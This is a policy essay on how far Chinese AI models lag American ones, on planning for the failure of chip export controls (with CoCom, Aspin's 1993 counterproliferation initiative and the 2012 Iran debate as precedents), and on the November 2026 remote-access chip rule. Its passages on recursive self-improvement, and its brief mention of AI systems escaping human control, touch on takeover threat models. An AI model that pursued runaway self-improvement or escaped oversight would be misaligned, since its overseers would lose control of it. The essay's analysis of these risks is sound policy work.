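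Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, tracked the least compute that any developer had used to reach each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index. That compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds progress of only 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay fixed.

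Analysts have few models to compare because most companies keep their training compute secret, and a single pair of models can produce absurd results. GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a method much like Scher's to check its main results, and also got a very wide range of estimates.

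The estimates also measure different things. Gundlach's excludes improvements in data, which Ho thinks account for most of the progress. Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed to train a model to an already achieved level falls. Progress at the frontier may be slower, because followers know that the level can be reached and can train on the leader's outputs. A planner asking when a rival will reach the leader's present level needs the catch-up rate, which is a reason to favour the higher estimates. But Scher's could be too high, since newer models may be better tuned to the tests, and some use more compute to answer each question.

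| Efficiency growth a year | Basis | Delay, gap of 6 | Delay, gap of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 16 months | 22 months |
| 3-fold | Older estimate, pre-training only | 11 months | 15 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 7 months | 9 months |
| 20-fold | Scher, best guess for catch-up | 5 months | 8 months |
| 60-fold | Scher, highest headline result | 4 months | 6 months |

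All the delays are based on hardware growing 2.5-fold a year. The efficiency estimates differ almost fortyfold, but the delays differ less than fourfold, so the formula is useful even with very poor data.

### Why the observed lag is shorter

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The best ones are now probably four to six months behind. With a gap of 6 and 3-fold efficiency growth, the formula gives 11 months, longer than either figure. Efficiency would have to grow nearly 9-fold a year to produce a seven-month lag, and nearly 30-fold to produce a five-month lag. Alternatively, the gap that matters may be smaller than the national totals suggest. At G = 7.5, a five-month lag corresponds to a gap of only 2.3.

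China could shrink the gap by concentrating its chips in a single laboratory. AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had five times China's compute, but that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had only about 15 per cent of the world's total. If China put 10 per cent of the world's compute into one national project while the American leader had 15 to 20 per cent, the leader would have at most twice as much compute, giving it a lead of at most four months. This possibility is partly why the group forecast a lag of three to six months, but it explains little of the lag so far. DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent of the world's compute at the time. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), did together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

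Copying probably explains more. In that essay Ho asks how a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute could keep up. Inventing better methods is unlikely to be enough, because testing ideas takes a lot of compute. Copying the leader's methods helps, but the leader can copy too, and a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. Distillation helps the follower most. Ho guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold, though the evidence is patchy and the gains vary greatly between tests.

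If distillation cuts a gap of 10 to about 3, the delay at G = 7.5 falls from 14 months to between six and seven, close to the average Epoch AI observed. Using the full gap of 10 with Scher's 20-fold rate also gives about seven months. Scher's rate already includes distillation, so a planner who applied both corrections would count it twice and underestimate the delay.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but the real lag grows and shrinks in cycles. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes how a leading laboratory pulls ahead with a new method, such as training models to reason, and others then work out what it did and close the gap. The formula can estimate the average lag over several cycles, but not when a particular cycle will end.

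### What could make the delay longer

Some methods work better with more compute, so the leader gains more from them even after everyone has copied them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in very small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. The paper attributes most of the measured progress to this change of design. The experiments were tiny by modern standards, so nobody knows how strong the effect is at the frontier.

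Recursive self-improvement could stretch the lead much further. Suppose the leader starts with 6 times the rival's effective compute, and the rival's grows 7.5-fold a year, but the leader's own AI speeds up its research until its effective compute grows 100-fold a year. The rival still reaches the leader's starting level after 11 months. By then the leader's effective compute has grown 60-fold, and the rival needs another two years to reach that new level.

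*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether such acceleration could sustain itself with no new chips or human researchers. The share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it does per unit of compute must both rise fast enough. The model expresses each as a return on research effort, which must exceed 1 because ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability.

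Efficiency growth accounts for more of the uncertainty in that result than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli measures the efficiency of running models, while the delay formula uses the efficiency of training them, but the two probably tend to rise together. If so, faster efficiency growth shortens the rival's delay when there is no explosion, but also makes a runaway lead more likely. Tadepalli leaves out the need for compute to run experiments and train models, which could slow progress. The AI Futures Project, which expects an explosion, calculates that because of such limits, a thousandfold increase in research talent would speed up progress only 25-fold.

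Deploying AI widely also takes longer than matching a model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run, so this estimate uses the national gap in compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of running models improves about 3-fold a year. If hardware also grows 2.5-fold a year, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 14 months to reach the leader's present capacity, about twice the average lag between models.

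### The adaptation buffer

The date when a rival catches up is a poor basis for planning, because it may never come. A rival could stay six months behind for a decade and still acquire every dangerous ability six months after the leader. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The best model keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of any given ability falls rapidly once somebody has achieved it. Toner compares this fall in cost to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces in an ordinary plot of land were enough.

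Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an AI ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. In that time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Planners can use the buffer to set a separate deadline for each danger, and it applies to threats from criminals and terrorists as well as China.

The length of the buffer depends on how the ability spreads. A group limited to a thousandth of the compute used to train a frontier model could train an equivalent model after about six years if training efficiency triples each year. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, it would take three years. But the group can skip training if somebody else publishes the weights. Open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, so the buffer for many abilities is already only months long, and chip controls lengthen it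 only by delaying publication.

In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in hacking. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that Moonshot released Kimi K3 only ten weeks later. K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested, so its release doesn't refute Amodei's estimate, but it does show why planners can't use a general score to estimate the buffer for one ability.

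Toner suggests that governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, for example by keeping new frontier models private for a time, and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. If the buffer is six months and a defence takes a year to build, work has to begin six months before the ability first appears. Toner concedes that the buffer may still be too short if several threats arrive together, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking, and is less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

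### Whether a few months matter

AI Futures Project thinks a short lead could be decisive. It expects an intelligence explosion around 2027 or 2028, and argues that small differences in enforcing chip controls could determine whether the United States or China dominates the future. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as accepting a lag of one or two years in models while putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner, an advantage that would matter little if American models became superintelligent first.

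This is right only if self-improvement takes off while the lead lasts and the leader turns it into an advantage that the rival can't undo in the following months. The timing of the lead therefore matters as much as its length. AI Futures Project concedes that China will be in a strong position if the takeoff comes in the 2030s. In that case, months gained in 2026 would have helped little for this purpose.

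Others expect advanced AI to change societies gradually. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that regulation, legal liability and the need for reorganisation and new infrastructure will delay adoption however capable the models are. If companies take years to adopt a model, how well they use it matters more than whether it is six months newer. Some of the evidence for this view is quickly becoming outdated. In a 2025 trial by the testing organisation METR, AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower. But METR's measurements, which Tadepalli uses, show that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every four months since 2023.

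In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that leads disappear too quickly to justify giving up safety rules for them, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. That figure exaggerates how far the lead has shrunk, since small gaps on public tests can hide a lag of many months. But Abiri's main point holds wherever the lead brings no lasting advantage, because a temporary gain does not justify permanent harm.

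The argument that AI will bring gradual change is more convincing for its benefits than for its harms. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and retrain its staff before it can rely on a new model, while a criminal gang can use one the day it appears. Even if no lead is decisive, a few extra months could let a power company fix its software before attackers have the tools to exploit it.

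## Deciding whether to plan for failure, and how openly

Extra months help a power company only if it uses them, and it has little reason to start fixing its software until somebody in authority warns of the danger. But a government that asks utilities, allies and chip companies to prepare for its export controls to fail also admits that it doubts them. If others act on that doubt, the plan could help cause the failure. Few people have worked through this problem for AI, but American officials faced the same problem with nuclear weapons in 1993 and 2012, and left good records.

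### The case for planning

Adam Segal and Sebastian Elbaum of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made the best-known case for planning in *What If China Wins the AI Race?* (*Foreign Affairs*, June 2025). Chinese models were closing the gap on benchmarks, so they wanted the US government to keep trying to win but also to prepare to finish second, or to share the world market with equally popular Chinese models. They thought the worst outcome would be a stronger China and an American industry that could neither keep up nor build on Chinese models. Most of their remedies are technical, such as making it easier for companies to switch models.

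China could win that competition by attracting customers with cheap models even if the export controls worked as intended. But the general advice to keep trying to prevent failure while preparing for it applies equally well to the controls.

In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the London think tank Chatham House starts instead from the technology, arguing that rivals will get around any single point of control, whether by smuggling or with better algorithms. It recommends layering several controls so that an adversary would have to defeat all of them at once: thresholds on training compute, limits on who can query a powerful model and how much, and identity checks on cloud customers.

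This argument supports backup controls more than preparing to live without any, and it works only if the layers fail independently. If each of three layers had a 50% chance of failing, all three would then fail one time in eight. But a Chinese company that publishes the weights of a strong model defeats all three layers for everyone who downloads it, so a government with layered controls still needs a plan for that case.

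Construction times are a better reason to plan early, before there is proof that the controls have failed. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. Power plants and transmission lines can take as long or longer. Security repairs are often slow too, because hospitals and utilities keep equipment for decades and can't switch it off whenever a supplier issues a fix. If rivals trail the frontier by six months, a four-year project has to start three and a half years before a capability appears at the frontier to be finished by the time rivals have it.

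Some supporters of the controls reason the same way. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that the controls had gained some time and that the question was how to use it, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*. Dan Wang, a writer quoted by the Lowy Institute, wants the United States to expand its power supply and revive its manufacturing, because China might otherwise do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

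### What defenders of strict controls object to

The best-known defenders of strict controls have disputed at length the claim that the controls have failed, but they have written almost nothing against planning for failure. Some of the objections to planning discussed here are therefore inferences from their position.

Supporters of the controls say they still work. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that the controls were never meant to block everything and only have to raise China's costs and slow it down. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, adds that they hurt more as models need more chips. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a podcast debate with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire said it was "not impossible" that by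 2027 or 2028 China would lack the compute for a frontier training run in any reasonable time. This is a good reason to think failure less likely, but a serious chance of failure is enough to justify planning for it. McGuire also conceded that the rules had loopholes, and that better algorithms might one day let a small open-weight model on a personal computer do dangerous things. McGuire thought the United States had no good answers to that problem, which supports making a contingency plan.

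Another objection is that planning for failure gives chip sellers an argument. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* comes closest to making this objection. The conservative think tank wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It argues against the sellers' claims that China will quickly develop alternatives if American firms stay out, and that selling would instead "addict" China to American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is only "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, which McGuire disputes in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. An official document that treated failure as likely would support the first of the sellers' claims, though American Compass does not say so itself.

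The sellers' conclusion still wouldn't follow, because if China is going to make its own chips whatever Washington does, selling it American ones only gives it more compute in the meantime. But people who conclude that the controls have failed tend to argue for some other policy. According to The Wire China, Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 and has since argued in *The New York Times* that they failed and that Washington should negotiate with Beijing over AI safety.

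Planning could also divert attention from enforcement. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, another think tank, told a House panel that "we need to first hold the line on export controls" (Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026)). He was ranking policies and did not mention contingency plans, so this objection too is partly a reconstruction. It has some force because the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, is small. American Compass notes that the profits from three smuggling cases were more than double the bureau's yearly enforcement budget for the controls. FDD Action (2026), FDD's lobbying arm, says that Congress can still act decisively on the manufacture of logic chips, and a Congress busy with plans for failure might miss the chance. But the people who would plan power lines or repair hospital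 software mostly work outside the bureau, and a separate budget for their work would remove much of the problem.

The fear that planning signals resignation, and so weakens allies' resolve, is reconstructed here rather than taken from a source, but it is plausible. Semafor's *US should prepare for possibility of losing AI race to China* (2025) summarised Segal and Elbaum as warning that the United States "needs to prepare itself to lose", which sounds more resigned than their essay does. Supporting the controls also costs allies money. According to American Compass, 70 per cent of ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet machines in 2024 were to China. A Dutch minister who read in an American plan that the controls would probably fail by 2028 might wonder why ASML should give up those sales in the meantime.

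The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. FDD's website even carries Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), a commentary on what would happen if China won.

### A small model of self-fulfilment

Let p be the probability that the controls fail and L the loss if they do. Planning costs c, cuts the loss from failure by r and, if the objectors are right, raises the probability of failure by d. Without a plan, the expected loss is p·L. With a plan, it is (p + d)(L − r) + c. Planning pays when it lowers the total, which happens if

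p·r > d(L − r) + c

The left side is the damage the plan prevents in cases where the controls would have failed anyway. The right side is the damage from the extra failures the plan causes, plus the cost of planning. The plan reduces the damage from these extra failures too.

Suppose the chance of failure is 50 per cent (p = 0.5), with L = 100, r = 20 and c = 2. The left side, the expected saving from the plan, is then 10, and the right side is 80d + 2. The plan is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of failure by more than 10 percentage points, from 50 per cent to above 60. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

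| Case | Change | Largest rise in the chance of failure at which planning pays |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | none | 10 points |
| Controls will probably hold | p = 0.2 | 2.5 points |
| Controls will probably fail | p = 0.8 | 17.5 points |
| Weak plan | r = 10 | 3.3 points |
| Strong plan | r = 40 | 30 points |
| Expensive plan | c = 5 | 6.3 points |

Doubling what a plan saves triples the self-inflicted damage it can do and still be worth making, while halving what it saves cuts that limit by two-thirds. The worst kind of plan is a document that worries allies but leads to nothing being built, because it does most of the damage (d) and saves little (r).

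The model also explains some of the disagreement. At p = 0.1, the plan's expected saving is 2, the same as c, so it isn't worth writing even if nobody reacts to it. A defender of the controls who thinks failure is that unlikely can reasonably refuse to plan. But p depends on what the controls are for. They have already failed to deny the Chinese military all access to advanced AI, so for that aim p is 1, planning can't raise it, and a plan is worth writing whenever r exceeds c. The self-fulfilment objection applies only where the controls still achieve something, such as limiting how widely China can deploy AI.

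The model's main simplification is to treat failure as all or nothing. A plan might instead make failure happen sooner. If the plan shortened a six-month lead by one month but started a four-year project three years sooner, it would usually be worthwhile.

### What evidence could bear on d

Nobody has measured d, the amount by which planning for failure makes failure more likely. Comparing how often controls fail with and without a plan would be misleading, because governments plan more when failure looks more likely. Plans and failures will therefore tend to occur together even if no plan ever caused a failure. An analyst could instead look for a plan that became public at a time unrelated to the state of the controls, such as through a yearly report that Congress requires or an accidental leak, and compare what sellers, allies and Beijing did just before and just after it became public.

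An American planning document probably would not change China's chip policy much, because China is already trying so hard to make its own chips that it could do little more. FDD points out that China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and wrote self-sufficiency into its *Made in China 2025* programme the following year, well before the controls. The document could have more effect on China's approach to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China does not obviously behave in public as if it were racing to build superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. A plan with a title about China winning could strengthen that idea, though there is already a great deal of similar talk. For example, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement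 telling President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Chip sellers have won export approvals without being able to quote official doubts about the controls. In November 2026, Reuters reported a House committee's finding that Washington had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months (the story is listed by the Council on Foreign Relations). Approvals like these can weaken the controls far more than a contingency plan could. Searching the sellers' testimony and lobbying papers would show how often they cite such plans. If they rarely do, this part of d is small.

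Allies are the hardest to predict. Analysts could watch whether Dutch and Japanese regulators grant more licences after Washington publishes a plan. But Chatham House complains that Washington's policy changes have already left the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unsure what to expect. They might be more willing to cooperate if Washington told them what would happen if the controls failed and kept to that plan, in which case d would be negative.

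These clues suggest that a sober plan would raise the chance of failure by a few percentage points at most. That is a guess, but the increase, d, would have to be several times larger before a good plan stopped being worth making.

### CoCom and open talk about leaks

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, is the closest precedent for the chip controls. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies, 17 countries by the end, used it to agree on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. American officials did not expect the controls to stop every transfer. In 1976, a Pentagon task force under Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, said the controls were meant to preserve lead time, and urged the government to protect manufacturing know-how more than finished products. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was using its lead in electronics to develop precision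 weapons that could offset the larger Soviet army.

Washington also talked openly about leaks in the controls. In 1985 the CIA published a long account of how Soviet agencies were obtaining Western technology. Two years later the public learned that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had supplied equipment that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. Admitting this failure in public strengthened enforcement rather than convincing people that the controls were hopeless. Congress imposed sanctions on the companies, and Japan toughened its penalties.

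CoCom's members planned its end less well. They agreed in late 1993 to dissolve it and closed it in March 1994, but its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, did not begin work until 1996. Williams records in *DOD's Counterproliferation Initiative* that arms controllers criticised the Clinton administration for disbanding CoCom without a replacement while also freeing exports of computers and telecommunications equipment.

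China differs from the Soviet Union in ways that weaken the comparison with CoCom. The Soviet Union traded little with the West, fell years behind in computing and then collapsed, so CoCom never had to deal with an adversary that caught up. China is one of the chip industry's biggest customers and trails by months. CoCom's history is good evidence that a government can discuss leaks without destroying its controls, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same when announcing that a rival may soon catch up.

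### The Pentagon adds protection to prevention

On 7 December 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin told the National Academy of Sciences that "a policy of prevention through denial won't be enough" against countries seeking nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Counterproliferation Initiative* (1993) reproduces the speech, and much of its reasoning could also apply to chip export controls. Aspin said that growing world trade made illicit shipments harder to detect, and that many countries no longer needed to import the technology because they were developing it at home. He took little comfort in a long lag, because a country four decades behind in 1993 would be level with the United States of 1953, which already had fission weapons.

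Aspin therefore announced the Defense Counterproliferation Initiative, which added protection against weapons of mass destruction to the existing effort to prevent their spread. The Pentagon would buy weapons that could reach underground sites, improve missile defences, plan for wars against enemies armed with weapons of mass destruction, triple the number of its experts at the intelligence community's nonproliferation centre and work with allies. Aspin insisted that prevention was still the main goal. The Department of Defense listed it first among the initiative's objectives and said the order was deliberate.

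Arms controllers saw the speech as "a declaration of war" on diplomacy, according to Williams, and thought Aspin was suggesting that failure was inevitable. The State Department feared losing its leading role and persuaded the White House to define counterproliferation as a subordinate part of nonproliferation. Nuclear weapons laboratories hoped the initiative would bring them needed funding, while the armed services expected it to take money from their budgets. Civilian officials had wanted $400 million a year for it, but the Pentagon planned to spend about $60 million to $80 million.

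Arms controllers raised the objection about resignation at once, despite Aspin's assurances. The damage they feared is much harder to find. A year and a half later, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. India, Pakistan and North Korea did later test nuclear weapons, but all three had begun their programmes long before the speech. The worry about diverted resources has a clearer basis. Dorsett's (1993) naval thesis analysed a single $40 million budget request that covered technology security, counterproliferation and export controls together.

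Aspin also argued that protection would help prevention. Countries would gain less from weapons that American forces could withstand, and neighbours that felt safer would have less reason to build their own. In the model's terms, a good plan could have a negative d. This argument is weaker for AI. Better defences reduce what a rival gains from AI hacking tools, but China also wants advanced AI for its factories, laboratories and companies, and American defences don't make it less useful there.

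Williams made the more practical criticism that the Pentagon had started with hardware. Williams thought it should first have worked out how such weapons would disrupt its operations, then changed training and doctrine, and bought equipment only for the problems that remained. Williams also passed on a story about a war game in which the generals left once a nuclear weapon went off, because the problem was too hard to think about. Planning can at least keep officials working on such problems.

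The Pentagon could carry out much of Aspin's plan with its own troops and equipment. Preparing for a rival's AI requires power companies, hospitals, software firms and banks to act, and most of them have no access to classified documents. Aspin was also planning for much weaker states with a handful of weapons, not for a peer with a technology that anybody can download.

### Refusing to plan for an Iranian bomb

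The United States tried the opposite approach in March 2012, when President Obama told a pro-Israel lobby group that Iran's leaders should understand that "I do not have a policy of containment" (White House's *President Obama at 2012 AIPAC Policy Conference* (2012)). In that debate, containment meant living with a nuclear-armed Iran and limiting the harm it could do. Obama's policy was to prevent Iran from getting the bomb.

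In September the Senate voted 90 to 1 for a resolution supporting this refusal, though it later died in the House (LegiScan, *Votes*, 2012). The text rejected any policy that relied on containing an Iran able to build nuclear weapons (U.S. Institute of Peace, *U.S. Senate Rejects Containment Policy on Iran*). Senator Lindsey Graham argued that containment would fail because every Sunni Arab state would want its own bomb and Iran would share the technology with terrorists (Congressional Record, 2012). Graham also meant the resolution to warn Iran's leaders against thinking they could build a bomb and wait for Washington to get used to it. He had addressed an earlier statement of the policy to anyone "listening in Tehran" (Congressional Record, separate page).

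Analysts planned for a nuclear Iran anyway, some quietly and others openly. *The Potential Consequences of a Nuclear Armed Iran*, a February 2010 study that the Pentagon later released in litigation, set aside how to stop Iran and examined how well the United States could respond once Iran had the bomb. Danielle Pletka of the American Enterprise Institute, an Iran hawk, said publicly that any strategy for before a country gets the bomb needs a matching one for after (Washington Examiner's *What to Do About Iran*).

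The fullest public plan was CNAS's *If All Else Fails* (Kahl, Pattani and Stokes, 2013), which supported trying to prevent an Iranian bomb but argued that prevention could fail even if Washington was willing to use force. Iran might build a weapon in secret, or get too close for anyone to stop it, before the United States had tried everything else, according to the summary in the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Obstacles to Containing a Nuclear-Armed Iran*. Policies improvised afterwards could be useless or make matters worse. Kahl, a former Pentagon official, conceded in an interview reposted by CNAS (2013) that an official Plan B might create the false impression that the administration was secretly preparing to "accept" an Iranian bomb, but he said that having no plan would be more dangerous.

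Leaving the work to a think tank weakened the signal but did not remove it. One article, headlined *Think Tank Aligned With Obama Gets Ready for a Nuclear Iran*, dwelt on how many people at CNAS had joined the administration. The refusal also became hard to reverse. Kahl and colleagues argued that once Obama had promised not to adopt containment, the United States could not abandon the promise without damaging its credibility.

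Iran still had no bomb when it fought Israel and the United States between 2023 and 2025. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) points out that this was presumably the time to build one or threaten to. Iran's not having a bomb is weak evidence on whether refusing to plan in public helped, because sanctions, sabotage, the 2015 nuclear agreement and military strikes came between the Senate's vote and that outcome.

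A similar refusal would be much less useful against China. Obama's refusal had some force because the United States could bomb Iran's nuclear sites and Iran had not yet decided to build a weapon. China has already decided to build advanced AI, has models only months behind the best American ones, and can retaliate with nuclear weapons. A nuclear test would also have made it obvious to everybody that prevention had failed. AI controls can fail gradually, and a government that refuses to discuss failure might not notice it.

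### Open plans, secret plans and other reasons

A government can publish its plan, classify it, or take the same measures for other reasons. Openness probably raises r, because more people can prepare, but also d, because more people can become discouraged. Suppose that in the model a secret plan saves 10 and raises the chance of failure by one percentage point, while an open plan saves 20 and raises it by five. With the other inputs unchanged, the secret plan is worth about 2 and the open one about 4. The open plan is better unless it raises the chance of failure by more than about seven points.

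Secrecy is still right for anything that would lose its value if the rival read it, including the concessions Washington would accept in a negotiation, its military options and the exact point at which it would give up a particular control. But secret plans can leak, and people may then suspect, as Kahl described, that the government says one thing in public and has privately accepted another. A leak does less harm if the government has already acknowledged that it has plans, even without publishing the details.

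Measures that are justified on other grounds avoid most of the signalling problem. A country can build power plants because demand for electricity is rising, and repair hospital software because criminals already attack it. If such a measure brings a benefit b whether or not the controls fail, it is worth taking when p·r + b > d(L − r) + c. If b is at least as large as c, and the measure doesn't make failure likelier, it is worthwhile however confident the government is in its controls. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* offers many such justifications. It describes several separate AI races, including one to bring AI into the economy while managing the disruption, which a country would want to do well even if China stopped competing. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, also rejects the idea of a contest with one finishing line and one winner.

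The weakness of this approach is that nobody sets a deadline. A utility responding to ordinary demand will build where it is profitable, at the pace its customers need, and a hospital that secures its software against today's criminals may settle for today's standard of security. Organisations can also use a general justification to pay for what they already wanted, as the weapons laboratories hoped to do in 1993. Somebody still has to check whether these projects will be enough by the time a rival might have the capability, and order more where they won't be.

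For AI, most of the plan should therefore be public and justified on other grounds wherever honest ones exist, with a small classified part for bargaining and military responses. The public part needs dates and named agencies, but not an official estimate of the chance that the controls will fail, which chip sellers would find more useful than anything else in it. Aspin's critics paid little attention to the assurance that prevention came first, so a government that publishes a plan would do better to increase the enforcement budget at the same time, where allies and smugglers can see it.

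## Tightening, trading or relaxing the controls

When export controls leak, a government can tighten them, sell the rival limited access under conditions, or drop the broad controls and keep only those aimed at military users. The United States has recently tried the first two together. In January 2026 it created a legal way to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and in November it restricted the renting of better chips abroad.

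The strongest argument for tightening the controls comes from people who expect AI to speed up its own development soon. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many China hawks believe the United States has only months in which its lead in compute could be decisive. They add that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing American laboratories, Washington can risk slowing them only if China slows too. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, argued in 2025 that controls would give the most leverage if the government kept them tight from then on. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. If the gap widens that way, smuggling will do more damage each year, because each smuggled chip will replace more Chinese ones.

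### The November 2026 rule

Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced Nvidia chips could legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

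The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), works around those opinions by controlling the chips rather than the rental. Anyone sending controlled chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know it will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another arms-embargoed country. A data centre that bought its chips to serve others also needs a licence before it switches to Chinese customers. Centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

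Morrison Foerster reports that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits it performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long, which gives the same result. The threshold is therefore

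12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

That is about 95 standard eight-chip servers. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of those would reach the limit.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 758 H100s about ten years. But DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model underlying R1, and 758 chips could do the same training in five months. The threshold therefore prevents a frontier training run but still allows someone to train a model that was impressive at the end of 2024.

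The rule is weaker against deployment than against training. The limit applies to a single data centre, or to several that share work and data as one system, and answering users' questions doesn't require the links between data centres that training does. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected operators would apparently stay under the limit at every one and still have 14,000 chips for inference. The rule also exempts the recommender systems that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs huge recommender systems and also develops frontier models, so somebody has to check which of these its rented chips are used for. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

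The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Smugglers tend to change routes, so the commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security advisor. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose status in the American licensing system.

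Its third part concerns chip design. Foundries must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and they have fewer ways to do so if the designer or its parent company is in a restricted country. This makes it harder to use shell companies to get processor dies from a foundry, as Huawei reportedly did with TSMC.

### Making the repair hold

An inspector can count the servers in a building but can't see who is using them from another country. The rule therefore relies on data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate their own customers, and they will do this carefully only if they expect the bureau to catch them when they don't.

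Suppose a smuggler earns a profit of π if a deal succeeds, and pays a fine of F if the authorities catch it, which happens with probability q. The deal loses money on average only if

F > π(1 − q)/q

For smuggling to lose money on average, the fine has to be more than nine times the profit if the authorities catch one deal in ten, more than four times if they catch one in five, and more than the profit itself if they catch half. If the true detection rate is near 10 per cent, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, hiring investigators would probably deter more smuggling than raising fines, because a front company can go bankrupt before it pays.

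Location checks could help investigators find missing chips. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip that replied that quickly to a server in Singapore could not be in Sanya, on China's southern coast, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can unplug the chip or block its replies, but the missing replies would give investigators a reason to visit. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill, would require location checks on advanced chips. These checks would not reveal a Chinese customer using a chip that had never left Malaysia.

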